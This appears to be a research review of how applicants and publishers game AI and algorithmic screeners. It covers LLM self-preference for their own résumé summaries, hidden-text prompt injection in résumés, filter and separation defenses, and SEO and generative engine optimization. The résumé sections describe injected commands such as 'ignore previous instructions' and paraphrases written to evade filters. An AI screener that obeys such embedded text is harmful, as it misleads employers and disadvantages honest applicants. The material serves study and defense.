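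An applicant can also sway a screener without hidden text, by having a language model do the writing. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) started with 2,245 human-written résumés from before generative AI was common. They had language models write a new opening summary for each one, based on the rest of the résumé. A model then compared its own summary with the human one and chose the stronger.

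Self-preference is the chance that the model picks its own text minus the chance that it picks the other. After the researchers adjusted for measurable features of the writing, such as length and tone, self-preference in the larger models ranged from 67% to 82%. A model with a self-preference of 82% picks its own summary 91 times out of 100. The three models they compared with human raters tended to pick their own summaries even when the raters thought the human version was better written.

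In a simulation, the screener shortlisted four of ten résumés. The pool held two résumés for each of five candidates, one with a summary written by a human and one with a summary written by the screener. Résumés with the screener's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting.

It is less clear that applicants need to use the same model as the employer. Comparing a model's text with a person's can't show whether the model prefers its own writing or AI writing in general. When Xu and colleagues compared models with each other, the results were mixed. After the same adjustment, DeepSeek-V3 favored its own summaries by 12 to 16 points, Llama 3.3 showed little preference, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. The shortlist simulation included no summaries from other models, so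 it shows only the advantage of using the screener's model over using no model.

They tested two remedies. In the first, they told the screener to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the text. In the second, they added two small models with little self-preference and took a majority vote.

| Screener | Original bias | After the instruction | After the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
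| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

These figures measure only bias, on which the vote appears to do better. Replacing the two small models with coin flips would cut the bias in half, to 41% for GPT-4o, but would make the screener worse at recognizing a good résumé. An employer would need to check that the panel still picks good candidates before relying on it.

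### Giving every applicant the same help

Because some applicants may have better writing tools than others, Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) propose in *Two Tickets are Better than One* that the employer run every résumé through its own language model, score both versions, and keep the higher score. The idea relies on a second rewrite changing a résumé much less than the first, as it did in their tests, so that applicants who have already used a good model gain little from another pass.

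Suppose a qualified applicant's original résumé scores below the cut-off. Rewriting it with a premium model would raise it above the cut-off 60% of the time, and with a free model 20% of the time, a gap of 40 points. If the employer's rewrite succeeds half the time, independently of the applicant's, the chances of acceptance rise to 80% and 60%, and the gap narrows to 20 points.

Cohen and colleagues assume that the employer wants to accept as many qualified people as possible without accepting anyone unqualified. They prove that the second ticket never widens the gap or lowers the share of qualified people accepted, as long as the best cut-off stays the same. The cut-off is sure to stay the same if the employer's model is no better than the best one applicants use, and it may also do so if the employer's model is better. They also prove that repeating the rewrite eventually removes the gap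 if the employer's model is at least as good as the applicants' best. Both results are therefore guaranteed only when the two models are equally good.

The experiment tested the scheme on 520 real résumés from designers and project managers. Half of the applicants could use GPT-4o, which was also the employer's model. When the other half had no model, the scheme cut the gap in acceptance rates between qualified designers in the two groups from 27 percentage points to 1, and raised the share of qualified designers accepted from 22% to 38%. For project managers, it cut the gap from 10 points to 5 and raised acceptance only from 11% to 14%. When the other half had GPT-4o-mini, which was free at the time, the gap was already small and the scheme barely changed it.

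The screener in this test measured word similarity, so the results don't show how a language model would respond to the rewrites. Even in the best case, the screener rejected 62% of the qualified designers.

### Does the help hide who is qualified?

The two-ticket scheme is based on the idea that AI polish hides real differences between people. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) tested this idea in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, using human readers instead of an AI screener. In 2023 they asked 343 people to write pitches for jobs or start-ups, in a field they had worked in and in one they hadn't. Each person wrote first without ChatGPT and then with it. About 800 people with hiring or investing experience estimated the chance that each writer was an expert.

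Cowgill and colleagues report that ChatGPT increased screening errors by 4% to 9%. With ChatGPT, pitches got slightly better ratings on average but became more alike, which made experts harder to pick out. Readers were also willing to pay about $2 more per pitch for a background check or market research.

The size of the damage depends on the measure. The 4% is a rise in the readers' uncertainty and the 9% is a rise in squared error on a logarithmic scale, while the ordinary average squared error rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, which could be due to chance. The readers also had little accuracy to lose. Half of the writers were experts, so a reader who answered "50%" every time would have had an error of 0.25, lower than the readers' 0.30 without ChatGPT.

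For writers from non-English-speaking countries, the effect was the opposite, and the estimates imply that ChatGPT lowered errors by about 16% on the logarithmic scale. Cowgill and colleagues explain that ChatGPT improved experts' pitches more than novices' in this group, perhaps because the experts knew the English terms of their trade and could guide the tool better. AI help can therefore make a signal more informative if the people who deserve higher grades gain the most from it.

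The readers knew which pitches had involved ChatGPT, so they could allow for it. Recruiters usually have to guess.

### Separating instructions from data

Employers can defend against hidden instructions more directly by keeping the résumé separate from their own instructions to the model. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) puts the résumé between markers and tells the model to treat everything inside them as data. It also deletes any copies of the markers from the résumé so that an applicant can't end the data section early.

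Before this step, three filters remove text that wouldn't show on the page, clean up disguised characters, and delete phrases that look like instructions to the screener. Barach tested different parts of the defense on 72 synthetic résumés with injected instructions. Half of the instructions used known wording, and half used paraphrases he chose to get past the phrase filter. An attack counted as successful only if it changed the screening result.

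| Defense | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Deleting phrases that look like instructions | 61% |
| Removing text that wouldn't show on the page | 33% |
| All three filters | 17% |
| Separation alone | 0% |

The zero is built into Barach's test, because the screener was a short program that always followed instructions outside the markers and never followed those inside. He acknowledges that a real language model would follow this rule only partly.

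Roy and colleagues ran the missing test on real models. When the résumés were not separated from the instructions, the four models complied with about 96% of the requests embedded in them. Separating the two and adding explicit rules about who may change a decision brought this below 6%. That is a large improvement from a simple change to the prompt, although an employer with 100,000 applicants might still care about the remaining few percent. Some attacks left the decision unchanged but distorted the model's stated reasons for it, which could mislead a recruiter who reviews them.

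Neither test included an attacker who kept trying. Barach wrote both the filters and the paraphrases meant to beat them, so the 17% figure could be much higher against applicants who share what works.

His detector, which flags suspicious résumés for a person to review, missed only four of the 72. All four had paraphrased instructions in plain view. He argues that applicants have no good option, because software can easily detect hidden instructions and recruiters can easily notice visible ones. The argument is reasonable if a person reads every résumé that makes the shortlist, but it fails if the software's decision is final.

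Separation also has no obvious effect on text that contains no instruction. The praise in Baxi and colleagues' experiment is a claim about the candidate, and it influenced DeepSeek-V3.2 as much as the instruction did when candidates were equal. A summary in the style the screener favors and a false claim to ten years of experience also contain no instruction. A screener that treats such a claim as data is working as intended, so the employer has to check whether the claim is true.

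## Field data: job applications since generative AI

In the ranking experiments, one added sentence could lift a résumé several places, so it matters how many real applicants try something similar. For *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Mohan Zhang and colleagues searched 196,682 résumés from the recruitment platform hireEZ for hidden text. A tool that matches applicants with jobs supplied 83,277 of them, dated from July 2024 to November 2025. The other 113,405 came from applicant tracking systems and go back to July 2019.

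Hidden text that looked like an attempt to sway the screening appeared in 2,030 résumés, or about 1%. In both sets, more than 90% of these résumés hid lists of skills, made-up experience, or requirements copied from the job posting, with no instruction to an AI. Commands such as "ignore previous instructions" appeared in only about one résumé in 900 in the newer set and one in 2,500 in the older one.

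Most of what applicants hide is therefore still keywords in white text, a trick already found in the 2019 résumés. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it has lasted because many modern screeners first sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education, and often match those against the job's requirements. Screeners can put a hidden skill in one of these fields, but "Hire Me" fits none of them. If College Recruiter is right that most employers still rank applicants by keywords, hiding keywords also makes more sense than hiding instructions.

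### How the detectors work

The researchers built two detectors. The first checks each piece of text in the file for signs that a person couldn't see it: a font smaller than 4 points, a color almost identical to the background, a patch of page that looks blank, or almost no ink. Because templates and file converters also leave invisible text behind, a language model then classifies each suspicious excerpt as deliberately hidden or not.

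The second detector gives a model pictures of the pages along with the text that software extracts from the file. The model looks for text that is missing from the pictures.

Zhang and colleagues ran both detectors on 62,029 résumés from the newer set and checked some of the results by hand.

| Which detector flagged the résumé | Résumés | Checked by hand | Deliberate hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|
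| Both | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the first | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Only the second | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

These checks imply that about 86% of the first detector's flags were correct, and 93% of the second's. The researchers used the first detector for the full count because it takes about one second per résumé instead of 25 and costs less than a hundredth as much.

They call the resulting 1% a conservative lower bound, which seems too confident. About one flag in seven is a false alarm, and removing those would lower the rate to roughly 0.9%. The detectors probably also miss some cases, but a sample of 100 is too small to show how many. If 1% of the unflagged résumés had hidden text, a sample that size would still contain none more than a third of the time. The true total would then be nearly double the number found.

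General-purpose detectors of prompt injection did much worse. In a test with 10,000 résumés, 100 of which had hidden text, two of these tools found only seven and five of the 100. A third found 87, but it flagged more than nine in ten of all the résumés, and fewer than 1% of its flags were correct. Such tools look for text that reads like an instruction, so they can miss a hidden list of programming languages, which differs from an ordinary list only in how it appears on the page.

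### Why hidden text became rarer

In the older set, the share of résumés with hidden text stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to late 2023. It rose to about 1.2% in 2024, then fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. If the older résumés are spread evenly over time, each half-year has about 8,700, and chance alone would rarely produce a drop that large. The newer set shows a similar fall, from around 1.5% in mid-2024 to 1.0% in late 2025. The study's abstract reports a noticeable increase over the past one to two years, which fits the data for 2024 but not for 2025.

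Zhang and colleagues suspect that applicants became more careful as employers became aware of hidden text. If they are right, deterrence worked, but they had no data on what applicants knew or feared, or on what happened to those whose hidden text an employer found.

At least three other explanations fit the same numbers. Applicants may have moved to hiding places that the detector doesn't check, as one did by putting code in the file data of a headshot. They may have realized that they don't need to hide keywords, because a chatbot can work them into visible sentences in seconds. Or other applicants may be sending more applications. The rate is a share of résumés, not of people, so if AI helps most applicants send twice as many applications while those who hide text send the same number as before, the rate falls by almost half even if no one stops hiding text.

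In the newer set, the estimated number of manipulated résumés kept growing even as the rate fell. The researchers calculated this number by multiplying each month's rate by the number of résumés the platform received. An employer who investigates every case would have had more work in late 2025 than a year earlier.

The study has no data on hiring outcomes, so it can't show whether hidden text helped anyone. The practice was spread widely among applicants. Entry-level and executive applicants used it somewhat more than average and managers somewhat less, but most groups differed by fractions of a percentage point.

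Fortune (2025) reported that 41% of US job seekers in a Greenhouse survey admitted to using hidden text to get past AI filters, but Greenhouse estimates that only 1% of applications contain it. Assuming everyone sends the same number of applications, both figures can be right only if the people who admit to using hidden text do so in about one in 40 of their applications. Some respondents may have defined hidden text more loosely than Greenhouse does.

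ManpowerGroup's 10% figure is easier to reconcile because it covers only the résumés the company scans with AI. Max Leaming, who leads the company's AI work, told The Independent that the share among all résumés is probably in single digits.

### More applications, with AI on both sides

Platforms' own records are the best guide to how many applications people send. LinkedIn reported in October 2026 that applications per applicant were up 30% on pre-pandemic levels, while hiring worldwide was down 30%. If the number of applicants hasn't changed, employers now receive almost twice as many applications for each person they hire.

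The increase is larger on Freelancer.com, a site where employers hire people for short online jobs. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, count an average of 29 applications per coding job in the two years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and 63 in the 20 months after. Users of the job platform Simplify sent an average of 45 applications each in May 2025, up from 22 a month in 2024, according to Burleigh (2026), in *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications*. Simplify's users probably apply for more jobs than most job seekers do.

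AI is only part of the reason. US job openings fell to a five-month low of 7.08 million in August 2026, and people apply more widely when jobs are scarce. But AI has made each extra application much easier to send. In June 2026 LinkedIn gave paying members a tool that fills in applications and adds cover letters (Hutchinson, 2026, *LinkedIn automates job application process for premium users*). LinkedIn also has an AI assistant that helps recruiters narrow down applications. LinkedIn's chief executive, Dan Shapero, says the assistant doesn't automatically reject anyone, but an applicant it ranks 900th out of 1,000 may notice little difference between that ranking and a rejection.

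How many employers use AI to screen applicants is much less certain:

- 25% of hiring managers use AI to screen applicants, according to a 2025 Greenhouse survey that UNLEASH's *Greenhouse* reports.
- About 90% of employers use it to filter or rank résumés, according to a World Economic Forum figure in The Star.
- 99% of hiring managers use it somewhere in the hiring process, according to a 2025 report by the consulting company Insight Global that Burleigh cites.

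The last figure includes tasks like scheduling interviews, so it is weak evidence about who reads the résumés. The first two are harder to reconcile. Greenhouse asked the most specific question and, because it sells AI hiring tools, has little reason to understate their use, but its result is more than a year old. Either way, automated résumé screening is common but not universal, and many applications still reach a human reader.

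### When anyone can write a tailored letter

Tailoring a cover letter to a job posting used to take some effort, so employers could treat a tailored letter as a signal, in Spence's sense, that the applicant was keen or able.

On April 19, 2023, Freelancer.com gave members on its higher paid plans a button that writes a tailored cover letter. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) studied 5.8 million applications to about 114,000 programming and marketing jobs over the eight months around the launch. It measured tailoring on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how closely a letter's most distinctive words matched those in the job posting.

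Using the button raised a letter's tailoring by about 1.3 standard deviations. People who used to write generic letters gained the most from access to it. Few users added much of their own writing, and more than three quarters of the AI-written letters were sent within a minute of the click.

Employers soon gave tailored letters less weight. Before the launch, a letter one standard deviation more tailored than another was about 0.5 percentage points more likely to get a callback, which on this site means a private chat with the employer. The average callback rate was about 7%. After the launch, the difference shrank by 52%, to about 0.24 points. The link between tailoring and job offers disappeared.

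Tailoring lost 70% of its value in letters written with the button. It also lost 36% in letters written without it, possibly because employers couldn't see who had used the button. The drop appeared in the first month. It was larger among employers who had hired on the site shortly before the launch (51%) than among the others (28%), and the recent hirers may have remembered what applications used to look like.

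Employers turned to work history instead. The site gives each worker a reputation score based on past jobs and reviews, and the link between that score and callbacks became 22% stronger. The score's link with offers didn't measurably change, and neither did the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a finished project.

Cui and colleagues found that tailoring earned a smaller reward at every level, so the 52% fall was not a side effect of letters bunching up at the top of the scale, where extra tailoring might never have mattered. It is less clear that the button alone caused the fall, because GPT-4 came out five weeks before the button and any worker could paste a job posting into a chatbot. The researchers could compare the letters of workers with and without the button, but they had no such comparison for employers, since every employer on the site went through the same change.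 The 52% fall is therefore better evidence about AI writing in general than about one tool.

It also describes a signal that was already weak before the launch, when differences in tailoring explained only about 0.03% of the variation in callbacks. After the launch, they explained about 0.01%. Each job had around 50 applicants, so most well-tailored letters had always failed.

The employers here read the letters themselves. Freelancer.com ranks applications automatically, but mostly by reputation and past performance, and the ranking ignores the letter, so applicants were not fooling a machine. When tailored letters became a less useful signal, employers noticed and adjusted, much like Frankel and Kartik's operator, who gives a score less weight after seeing that people game it. An automated screener that scores tailored text highly would keep doing so until someone retrained or replaced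 it.

### Whether the letters still mean anything

Callbacks measure how much weight employers give to letters, but not whether a good letter still comes from a good worker. Galdin and Silbert address that question more directly, using 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs on the same site from January 2021 to July 2024. They had a language model grade letters from 0 to 18 on points such as whether the applicant had read the job posting and understood the task. They also measured effort as the time between opening the posting and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

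When the same worker spent longer on an application, the letter scored higher. Workers whose letters scored higher were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers seemed to know this, since a letter that scored one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chances as much as asking for $26 less, on jobs that paid between $30 and $250.

By the spring of 2024, the same improvement was worth only $15. The score no longer predicted a five-star rating, and among letters written with the site's tool, those that took longer scored lower. Scores were more spread out than before ChatGPT, but employers could no longer use the differences to tell who had made an effort.

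Workers who spent longer on an application were still more likely to earn five stars, but employers can't see how long a worker spent. Cui and colleagues found something similar among people who used the button. When a worker spent about three minutes longer than usual before sending an AI-written letter, the chance of an offer was higher by two thirds of the average rate. This doesn't prove that editing helps, because workers may take more care over jobs that suit them.

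### A simulated market without letters

To estimate how much the loss of this signal could matter, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market and fitted it to data from before ChatGPT. In the model, workers differ in ability and in the lowest pay they would accept. More able workers find it easier to put effort into a letter, employers infer ability from the letter, and workers also compete on price. They then removed the letters from the model and let workers and employers adjust.

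The table separates what the two studies observed from what the model predicts.

| Measure | Observed on Freelancer.com | Simulated market without letters |
|---|---|---|
| Share of jobs that lead to a hire | No measurable change (Cui and colleagues); 3% lower (Galdin and Silbert) | 1.5% lower |
| Average winning bid | No measurable change (Cui and colleagues); from $113 to $108 (Galdin and Silbert) | From $108 to $103 |
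| How often employers hire workers in the top fifth by ability | Not measured | 19% less often |
| How often employers hire workers in the bottom fifth by ability | Not measured | 14% more often |
| How often employers hire newcomers | Not reported | 6.7% less often |

Able workers do worse in the simulation because employers can no longer identify them, and because they tend to need higher pay, which makes it hard for them to compete by bidding less. Workers who are both able and expensive are hired 24% less often. Employers are about as well off as before, because they get less capable workers but pay them less. Workers as a group lose about 4% of what they gain from the market, even though they no longer spend any time on letters.

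The 19% and 14% depend heavily on the model, since nobody measured ability directly. The model estimates it largely from the effort workers put into their letters, so it would underrate a busy expert who writes only two lines. Workers with higher estimated ability did earn five-star ratings more often, which gives the estimates some support. The simulation also goes further than the real market had gone by 2024, when employers still gave letters some weight. The two figures are therefore better read as a forecast of where such a market could end up than as a measurement of AI's effect on it.

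### Do the two studies conflict?

The two studies don't conflict over the amount of hiring. An employer who can no longer spot the best applicant usually still hires someone, so total hiring can hold steady while weaker applicants get the jobs. Cui and colleagues had no measure of ability, so they couldn't have seen such a shift. They found that workers finished as many jobs as before, and Galdin and Silbert found a drop of only about 1% over a longer period. That is mildly reassuring, though workers can finish a job and still do it badly.

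The findings are harder to reconcile on whether work history can replace the letters. Cui and colleagues think it partly did, since hiring held up. In Galdin and Silbert's model, however, a worker's reputation, country and speed in finding the job posting together explain only about 3% of the differences in ability. By that estimate, an employer who relies on reputation instead recovers very little of the information the letters used to provide.

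The disagreement is partly about the meaning of "ability". In the model, it means only the kind of ability that a letter could signal, but reviews may reveal other useful things, such as whether someone delivers on time. Employers' actual choices show that they value reviews. Before ChatGPT, a reputation one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances as much as bidding $28 less. By the spring of 2024, it helped as much as bidding $46 less. Both studies therefore observed a move toward reputation, and they differ only on how well relying on it works.

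### Who loses when employers rely on reputation

A track record is much harder to fake than a cover letter, because an applicant has to complete real jobs for real clients to earn one. But relying on track records works only for applicants who already have one.

Cui and colleagues warn that the shift may favor established workers over newcomers, but they don't measure it. The best estimate comes from Galdin and Silbert's simulation, in which employers hire newcomers 6.7% less often, workers with a poor reputation 7.5% less often, and workers with the best reputations 2.2% more often. Newcomers' real loss could be larger, because the simulation keeps employers' direct preference for experienced workers at its level before ChatGPT.

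One set of observed figures, however, suggests that employers didn't stop looking at newcomers after ChatGPT. Newcomers sent 12.5% of all applications before ChatGPT and 20.7% after it. Their share of the applications that employers appear to have considered rose from 8% to 15%. A newcomer's application was therefore 64% as likely as the average one to be considered before ChatGPT, and 72% as likely afterward. The researchers inferred which applications employers considered from clicks, rankings and arrival times, so these figures are rough. The study doesn't report how often employers hired newcomers.

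The average for newcomers also combines gains for some with losses for others. In 2021, an excellent programmer with no reviews could stand out by spending two minutes on a careful letter. Now a poor programmer with no reviews can send a careful letter too, and the employer has no reason to prefer either. This helps the poor programmer and deprives the excellent one of a quick way to get a first job. In the simulation, the gaps between able and less able workers are much larger than the gaps between newcomers and veterans.

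The effect could also build up over time, because a newcomer who misses out on a first job also misses the review that would have helped them get a second. Neither study follows workers long enough to see this, and Cui and colleagues have only about five months of data after the launch.

Freelancer.com is probably a mild case, because most applications there come from people with some record on the site. School leavers and college applicants have no comparable record. Employers who stop trusting what they write will have to rely on grades, well-known schools and personal contacts, as Qian and Yu's theory of hiring on credentials predicts. Galdin and Silbert suggest short trial hires, so that employers can judge people by their work. But an employer with 63 applicants for a job can offer trials to only a few, and still has to choose which ones.

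## Field data: search engines and search engine optimization

In the late 1990s, search engines began using reputation to rank pages, much as employers on Freelancer.com turned to reputation when cover letters became much less informative. Until then, search engines had ranked a page mainly by its own words, which its publisher controls. Google also counted links from other pages as a kind of reputation, and publishers have been adapting to Google's changes ever since.

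Search engine optimization (SEO) means changing a website so that it ranks higher. *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions* (2024) values the SEO industry at $80 billion and cites a study in which 58% of more than 250,000 search results were certainly optimized. *A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (2019) separates "white hat" techniques, which search engines approve of, from "black hat" ones, which they penalize. An approved technique can still raise a page's rank without making the page more useful, so this distinction doesn't separate improvement from gaming.

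### From words to links

The first search engines ranked a page higher the more often it contained the search terms. Publishers responded with keyword stuffing, repeating a phrase like "cheap flights" dozens of times, sometimes in hidden text, a technique also used on résumés. Repetition took almost no effort, so word counts soon became a poor way to judge a page.

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, ranked pages partly by a score called PageRank, which they published in 1998. Imagine someone who clicks on random links forever, except that 15% of the time they jump to a random page instead. A page's PageRank is the share of time this person spends on it:

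$$PR(p) = \frac{1-d}{N} + d \sum_{q \to p} \frac{PR(q)}{L(q)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pages on the web, $d$ is usually 0.85, the sum covers every page $q$ that links to $p$, and $L(q)$ is the number of links on $q$. A link is therefore worth most when it comes from a page with a high PageRank and few other links.

Words alone no longer put a page at the top of the results, and links from respected sites were hard to get. But the first term of the PageRank formula gives every page a little PageRank even if nobody links to it, and making pages is easy. Suppose a spammer builds a link farm of 1,000 pages that all link to a single target. The target's PageRank rises to about 128 times the average. If the target links back only to those 1,000 pages, so that the random clicker keeps returning, it rises to about 460 times the average. *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings* describes link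 spam as probably still the most common black-hat tactic.

### Penalties for thin pages and bought links

By 2010, "content farms" were publishing thousands of short articles written around popular searches. Google's Panda update, in February 2011, lowered the ranking of sites with a lot of thin or copied text. Weak pages could now lower the ranking of good pages on the same site. The Penguin update of April 2012 penalized link schemes, so publishers that bought links could lose traffic. Some site owners had to find the links they had paid for and ask for their removal.

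A spammer who lost one site could still register another domain for a few dollars, and could still cheaply hire freelance writers to produce original text with little substance. Google then added machine learning systems, RankBrain in 2015 and later BERT, which *The enshittification of online search?* (2025) credits with interpreting searches better. That made repeating an exact phrase less useful, but publishers could still write long pages, with the expected headings, on topics they knew little about.

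Language models then made long text almost effortless to produce. In March 2024 Google banned "scaled content abuse", meaning publishing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people or software write them. It also banned buying expired domains for their old reputation and using a trusted site's reputation to rank unrelated pages. Filling one site with AI text now risks a penalty for the whole site. A publisher can still spread AI text over many sites, or add moderate amounts to a site that has a real purpose. Google has to infer the purpose from the pages.

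That April, Google said its changes had cut low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 45%. It didn't publish the underlying data, so outsiders can't check the figure. Still, Google sees things they don't, including the spam that never reaches the results.

### A year of product reviews

Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, made the most thorough outside check of search results. They collected the top 20 results for 7,392 searches, such as "best headphones" and "best anvils", from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a privacy service that passes on Google's results. They did this once in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. Google made eleven substantial changes to its ranking in that time.

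Many review sites use affiliate links, which earn the site a commission when a reader buys through them. A site can earn commissions without testing any products. The researchers counted these links, measured features of the text such as how repetitive it was, and sorted the most common sites by hand into groups such as magazines, review farms and outright spam. For comparison, they ran the same searches on ChatNoir, a research search engine that ranks a fixed collection of pages by their words.

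| Engine | Results with affiliate links | Spam among the most common sites |
|---|---|---|
| Startpage (Google) | 29% | 9% |
| Bing | 42% | 23% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 31% |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 3% |

Only about 2% of pages in ChatNoir's underlying collection had affiliate links, so every engine returned such pages at a far higher rate than they occur on the web. According to the study's abstract, the majority of search results use affiliate marketing, but by these figures the share is well under half. Nobody optimizes pages for ChatNoir, though somebody would if it had Google's users, so its low spam rate doesn't show that ranking by words has become safe.

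Pages near the top had more affiliate links and more repetitive text on average. The correlation between rank and affiliate links was almost perfect, at −0.99, but it was calculated from only 20 averages, one for each position, so it is of little use for predicting where any single page will rank.

Google's updates had temporary effects. After two updates in August and September 2022, several spam sites disappeared from the Startpage results, and the number of links on the most affiliate-heavy pages fell sharply. Smaller drops followed updates in February and April 2023. Between updates, affiliate pages slowly recovered. Bevendorff and colleagues conclude that this is most likely a constant back-and-forth in which neither side wins for good.

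Over the year as a whole, affiliate spam in Google's results fell somewhat. Bing's most affiliate-heavy pages had almost 70% fewer affiliate links in August 2023 than in February. Yet the text of the pages became more repetitive on all three engines. One explanation is that the engines got better at removing pages with many affiliate links, an obvious sign of spam, while the poor writing that those links were supposed to indicate kept getting worse.

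Google replied that product reviews don't represent search as a whole, and that the study had found Google improving and ahead of its rivals. Both points are fair, and the study has other limits. Good review sites also use affiliate links, simple text can be good, and no users judged whether the results helped them. The study had no comparison group, so some of the drops after updates may have had other causes. The data end in September 2023, before the rules on scaled content.

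### Later measurements

*Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) looked at searches for which little reliable material exists. Google's three general updates and two spam updates during the study had no large effect on the average quality of the sites it returned, although quality may have changed for particular kinds of search. Yet only 36% of the pages returned for a search in October 2023 were still returned for it in March 2024. An update can evidently replace most of the results without improving them, so a spammer's complaint about losing traffic after an update isn't evidence that users got better results.

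Google released more spam updates in August and September 2026. It may also have started to interfere with how publishers learn where their pages rank. According to trade press reports cited in *User First Intelligence* (2026), Google has sent altered result pages since September 2026 to software it suspects of tracking rankings. On the altered pages, social media and forum sites replace the sites being tracked. One tracking service found that 8% of the result pages it received were altered, and the SEO company Ahrefs estimates that the share is 5% to 20%, depending on the service.

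If the reports are right, this defense works differently from a new ranking rule. Gaming takes no more effort than before, but it is harder to tell what works. The defense also hurts honest publishers who use the same trackers, as well as researchers. Bevendorff and colleagues collected their results automatically, and anyone repeating their study today would have to check that Google was showing them the same results as everyone else.

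### Competitions between authors

Web pages change for many reasons, and outsiders rarely know which changes were attempts to rank higher. Oren Kurland, Moshe Tennenholtz and their colleagues at the Technion in Israel therefore run competitions in which every author's goal is a high ranking.

*Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory* (Raifer, Raiber and colleagues, 2017) describes the first of these competitions, in which 52 students competed over 31 search queries for eight rounds, usually five to a query. All started with the same example of a relevant document, wrote texts of up to 150 words, and earned course credit for ranking high. After each round they saw the ranking and everyone's text, but never the ranking rule, which penalized keyword stuffing and put exact copies last.

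The losers gradually copied the winners. Documents that lost at least four rounds in a row before winning became more like the previous winners on measures such as the share of query words they contained, whether they had started with higher or lower values. Winning texts also tended to become more repetitive over time, despite the penalty for stuffing.

Copying the winner makes sense when the ranking rule is secret. Suppose the ranking depends on one feature that has a single best value, and a text at 0.6 beats yours at 0.2. The best value must be above 0.2, because otherwise yours would have won. Moving lower can't help, and a step toward 0.6 is the change that takes the least effort and might. Raifer and colleagues prove a version of this for authors who want to minimize their regret over what they could have done had they known the rule. They could also predict quite well which losers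 would win next without using the rule. A program that tracked how each text had changed, mostly in relation to the last winner, labeled 88% of texts correctly, while always predicting another loss would have been right 75% of the time.

Here too, authors can learn about a secret ranking rule from its results, but secrecy does change what they write. When everyone copies the top-ranked text, the evaluator may still rank the texts correctly, but users have less variety to choose from.

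*A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* proves that ranking purely by relevance can have the same effect. The standard principle in the field is to order pages by how likely each is to satisfy the person searching. This gives the best possible ranking of existing pages, but it can lead to worse pages later. Suppose 60% of the people who search for "jaguar" want the car and 40% want the animal. The principle puts every good page about the car above every page about the animal. Authors who could write about either will then choose the car, and eventually the 40% who want the animal will find nothing.

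One possible remedy is to give less credit to a page that resembles those ranked above it, which directly lowers the reward for copying. *Search results diversification in competitive search* (Mordo, Reinman and colleagues, 2025) studies this remedy in the same kind of competition.

### Language models as authors and rankers

In a later student competition, each text had to rank well for several queries at once. Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) prove in *Competitive Retrieval* that such a contest may have no stable outcome, so authors can keep revising forever. The students again copied winners, more so when they weren't allowed to use AI tools. They also found it much harder to rank high for several queries when the ranker was a neural network. The neural ranker may be harder to manipulate, or it may just make ranking high harder even for good texts.

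*CSP* (Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues, 2025) replaced the students with small language models, which competed for 30 rounds in groups of four or five. The models had instructions to stay close to their original document and, in some versions, not to copy. Even so, their texts became less diverse than the students' had. The choice of model affected how the competition went more than the choice of ranking rule did.

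AI tools reduced copying among students, yet AI authors produced more similar texts than students did. Both can be true because two authors can end up with similar texts without copying each other if the same model writes for both. In the competitions between models, every author in a game ran on the same model and differed only in persona, which probably accounts for part of the similarity. Real publishers use several models, although a few are very widely used.

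*RLRF* (2025) uses the ranker's feedback to train language models that write documents. The trained models outperform models that only get a few examples in their prompt. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2025) found that a language model was better at promoting a document when the ranker used the same model. Similarly, language models screening résumés often preferred summaries they had written themselves.

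These competitions are small, with short texts, no links and no money at stake. They're better evidence of the direction in which authors change their texts than of how fast the web is changing.

### Writing to be cited by AI

Many people now read an AI-written answer instead of a list of links. To write the answer, an AI assistant searches the web, passes some pages to a language model, and cites a few of them. Generative engine optimization (GEO) means writing so that these answers cite or recommend you.

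Aggarwal and colleagues named the practice in 2023. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) describes their experiment. They gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for each query, rewrote one in various ways, and measured that result's share of the answer, giving earlier words more weight. Adding quotations raised the average share from 19.3% to 27.2%, a relative gain of 41%. Keyword stuffing lowered it to 17.7%.

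GEO vendors have quoted the 41% (usually as "up to 40%") ever since, but it applies only to a page that the assistant has already retrieved. In practice, a rewrite can also affect retrieval. Martinez reports on SAGEO Arena, a 2026 test that included retrieval and used about 171,000 documents. Rewriting a page's main text made the page about 9% less likely to be among the first 20 retrieved and 6% less likely to be cited.

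The original experiment also let only one publisher optimize. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested such methods on about 1,900 queries, covering three kinds of product recommendation and three kinds of question. Only three of 54 combinations of method and subject moved a page up by a statistically significant amount, and none did with a second model as the assistant. The largest average gain, about a third of a place, came from adding a summary at the top of a retail product's page. Putting the same kind of page first in the list that the assistant read moved it up 2.8 places, so ordinary SEO still mattered much more.

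They then let up to ten publishers use the same method. The average gain fell steadily as more publishers used it, and was close to zero when all ten did. This is mostly because ten pages can't all move up, as was also true of the résumé injectors. This doesn't determine whether the answers get better or worse as more publishers use the method.

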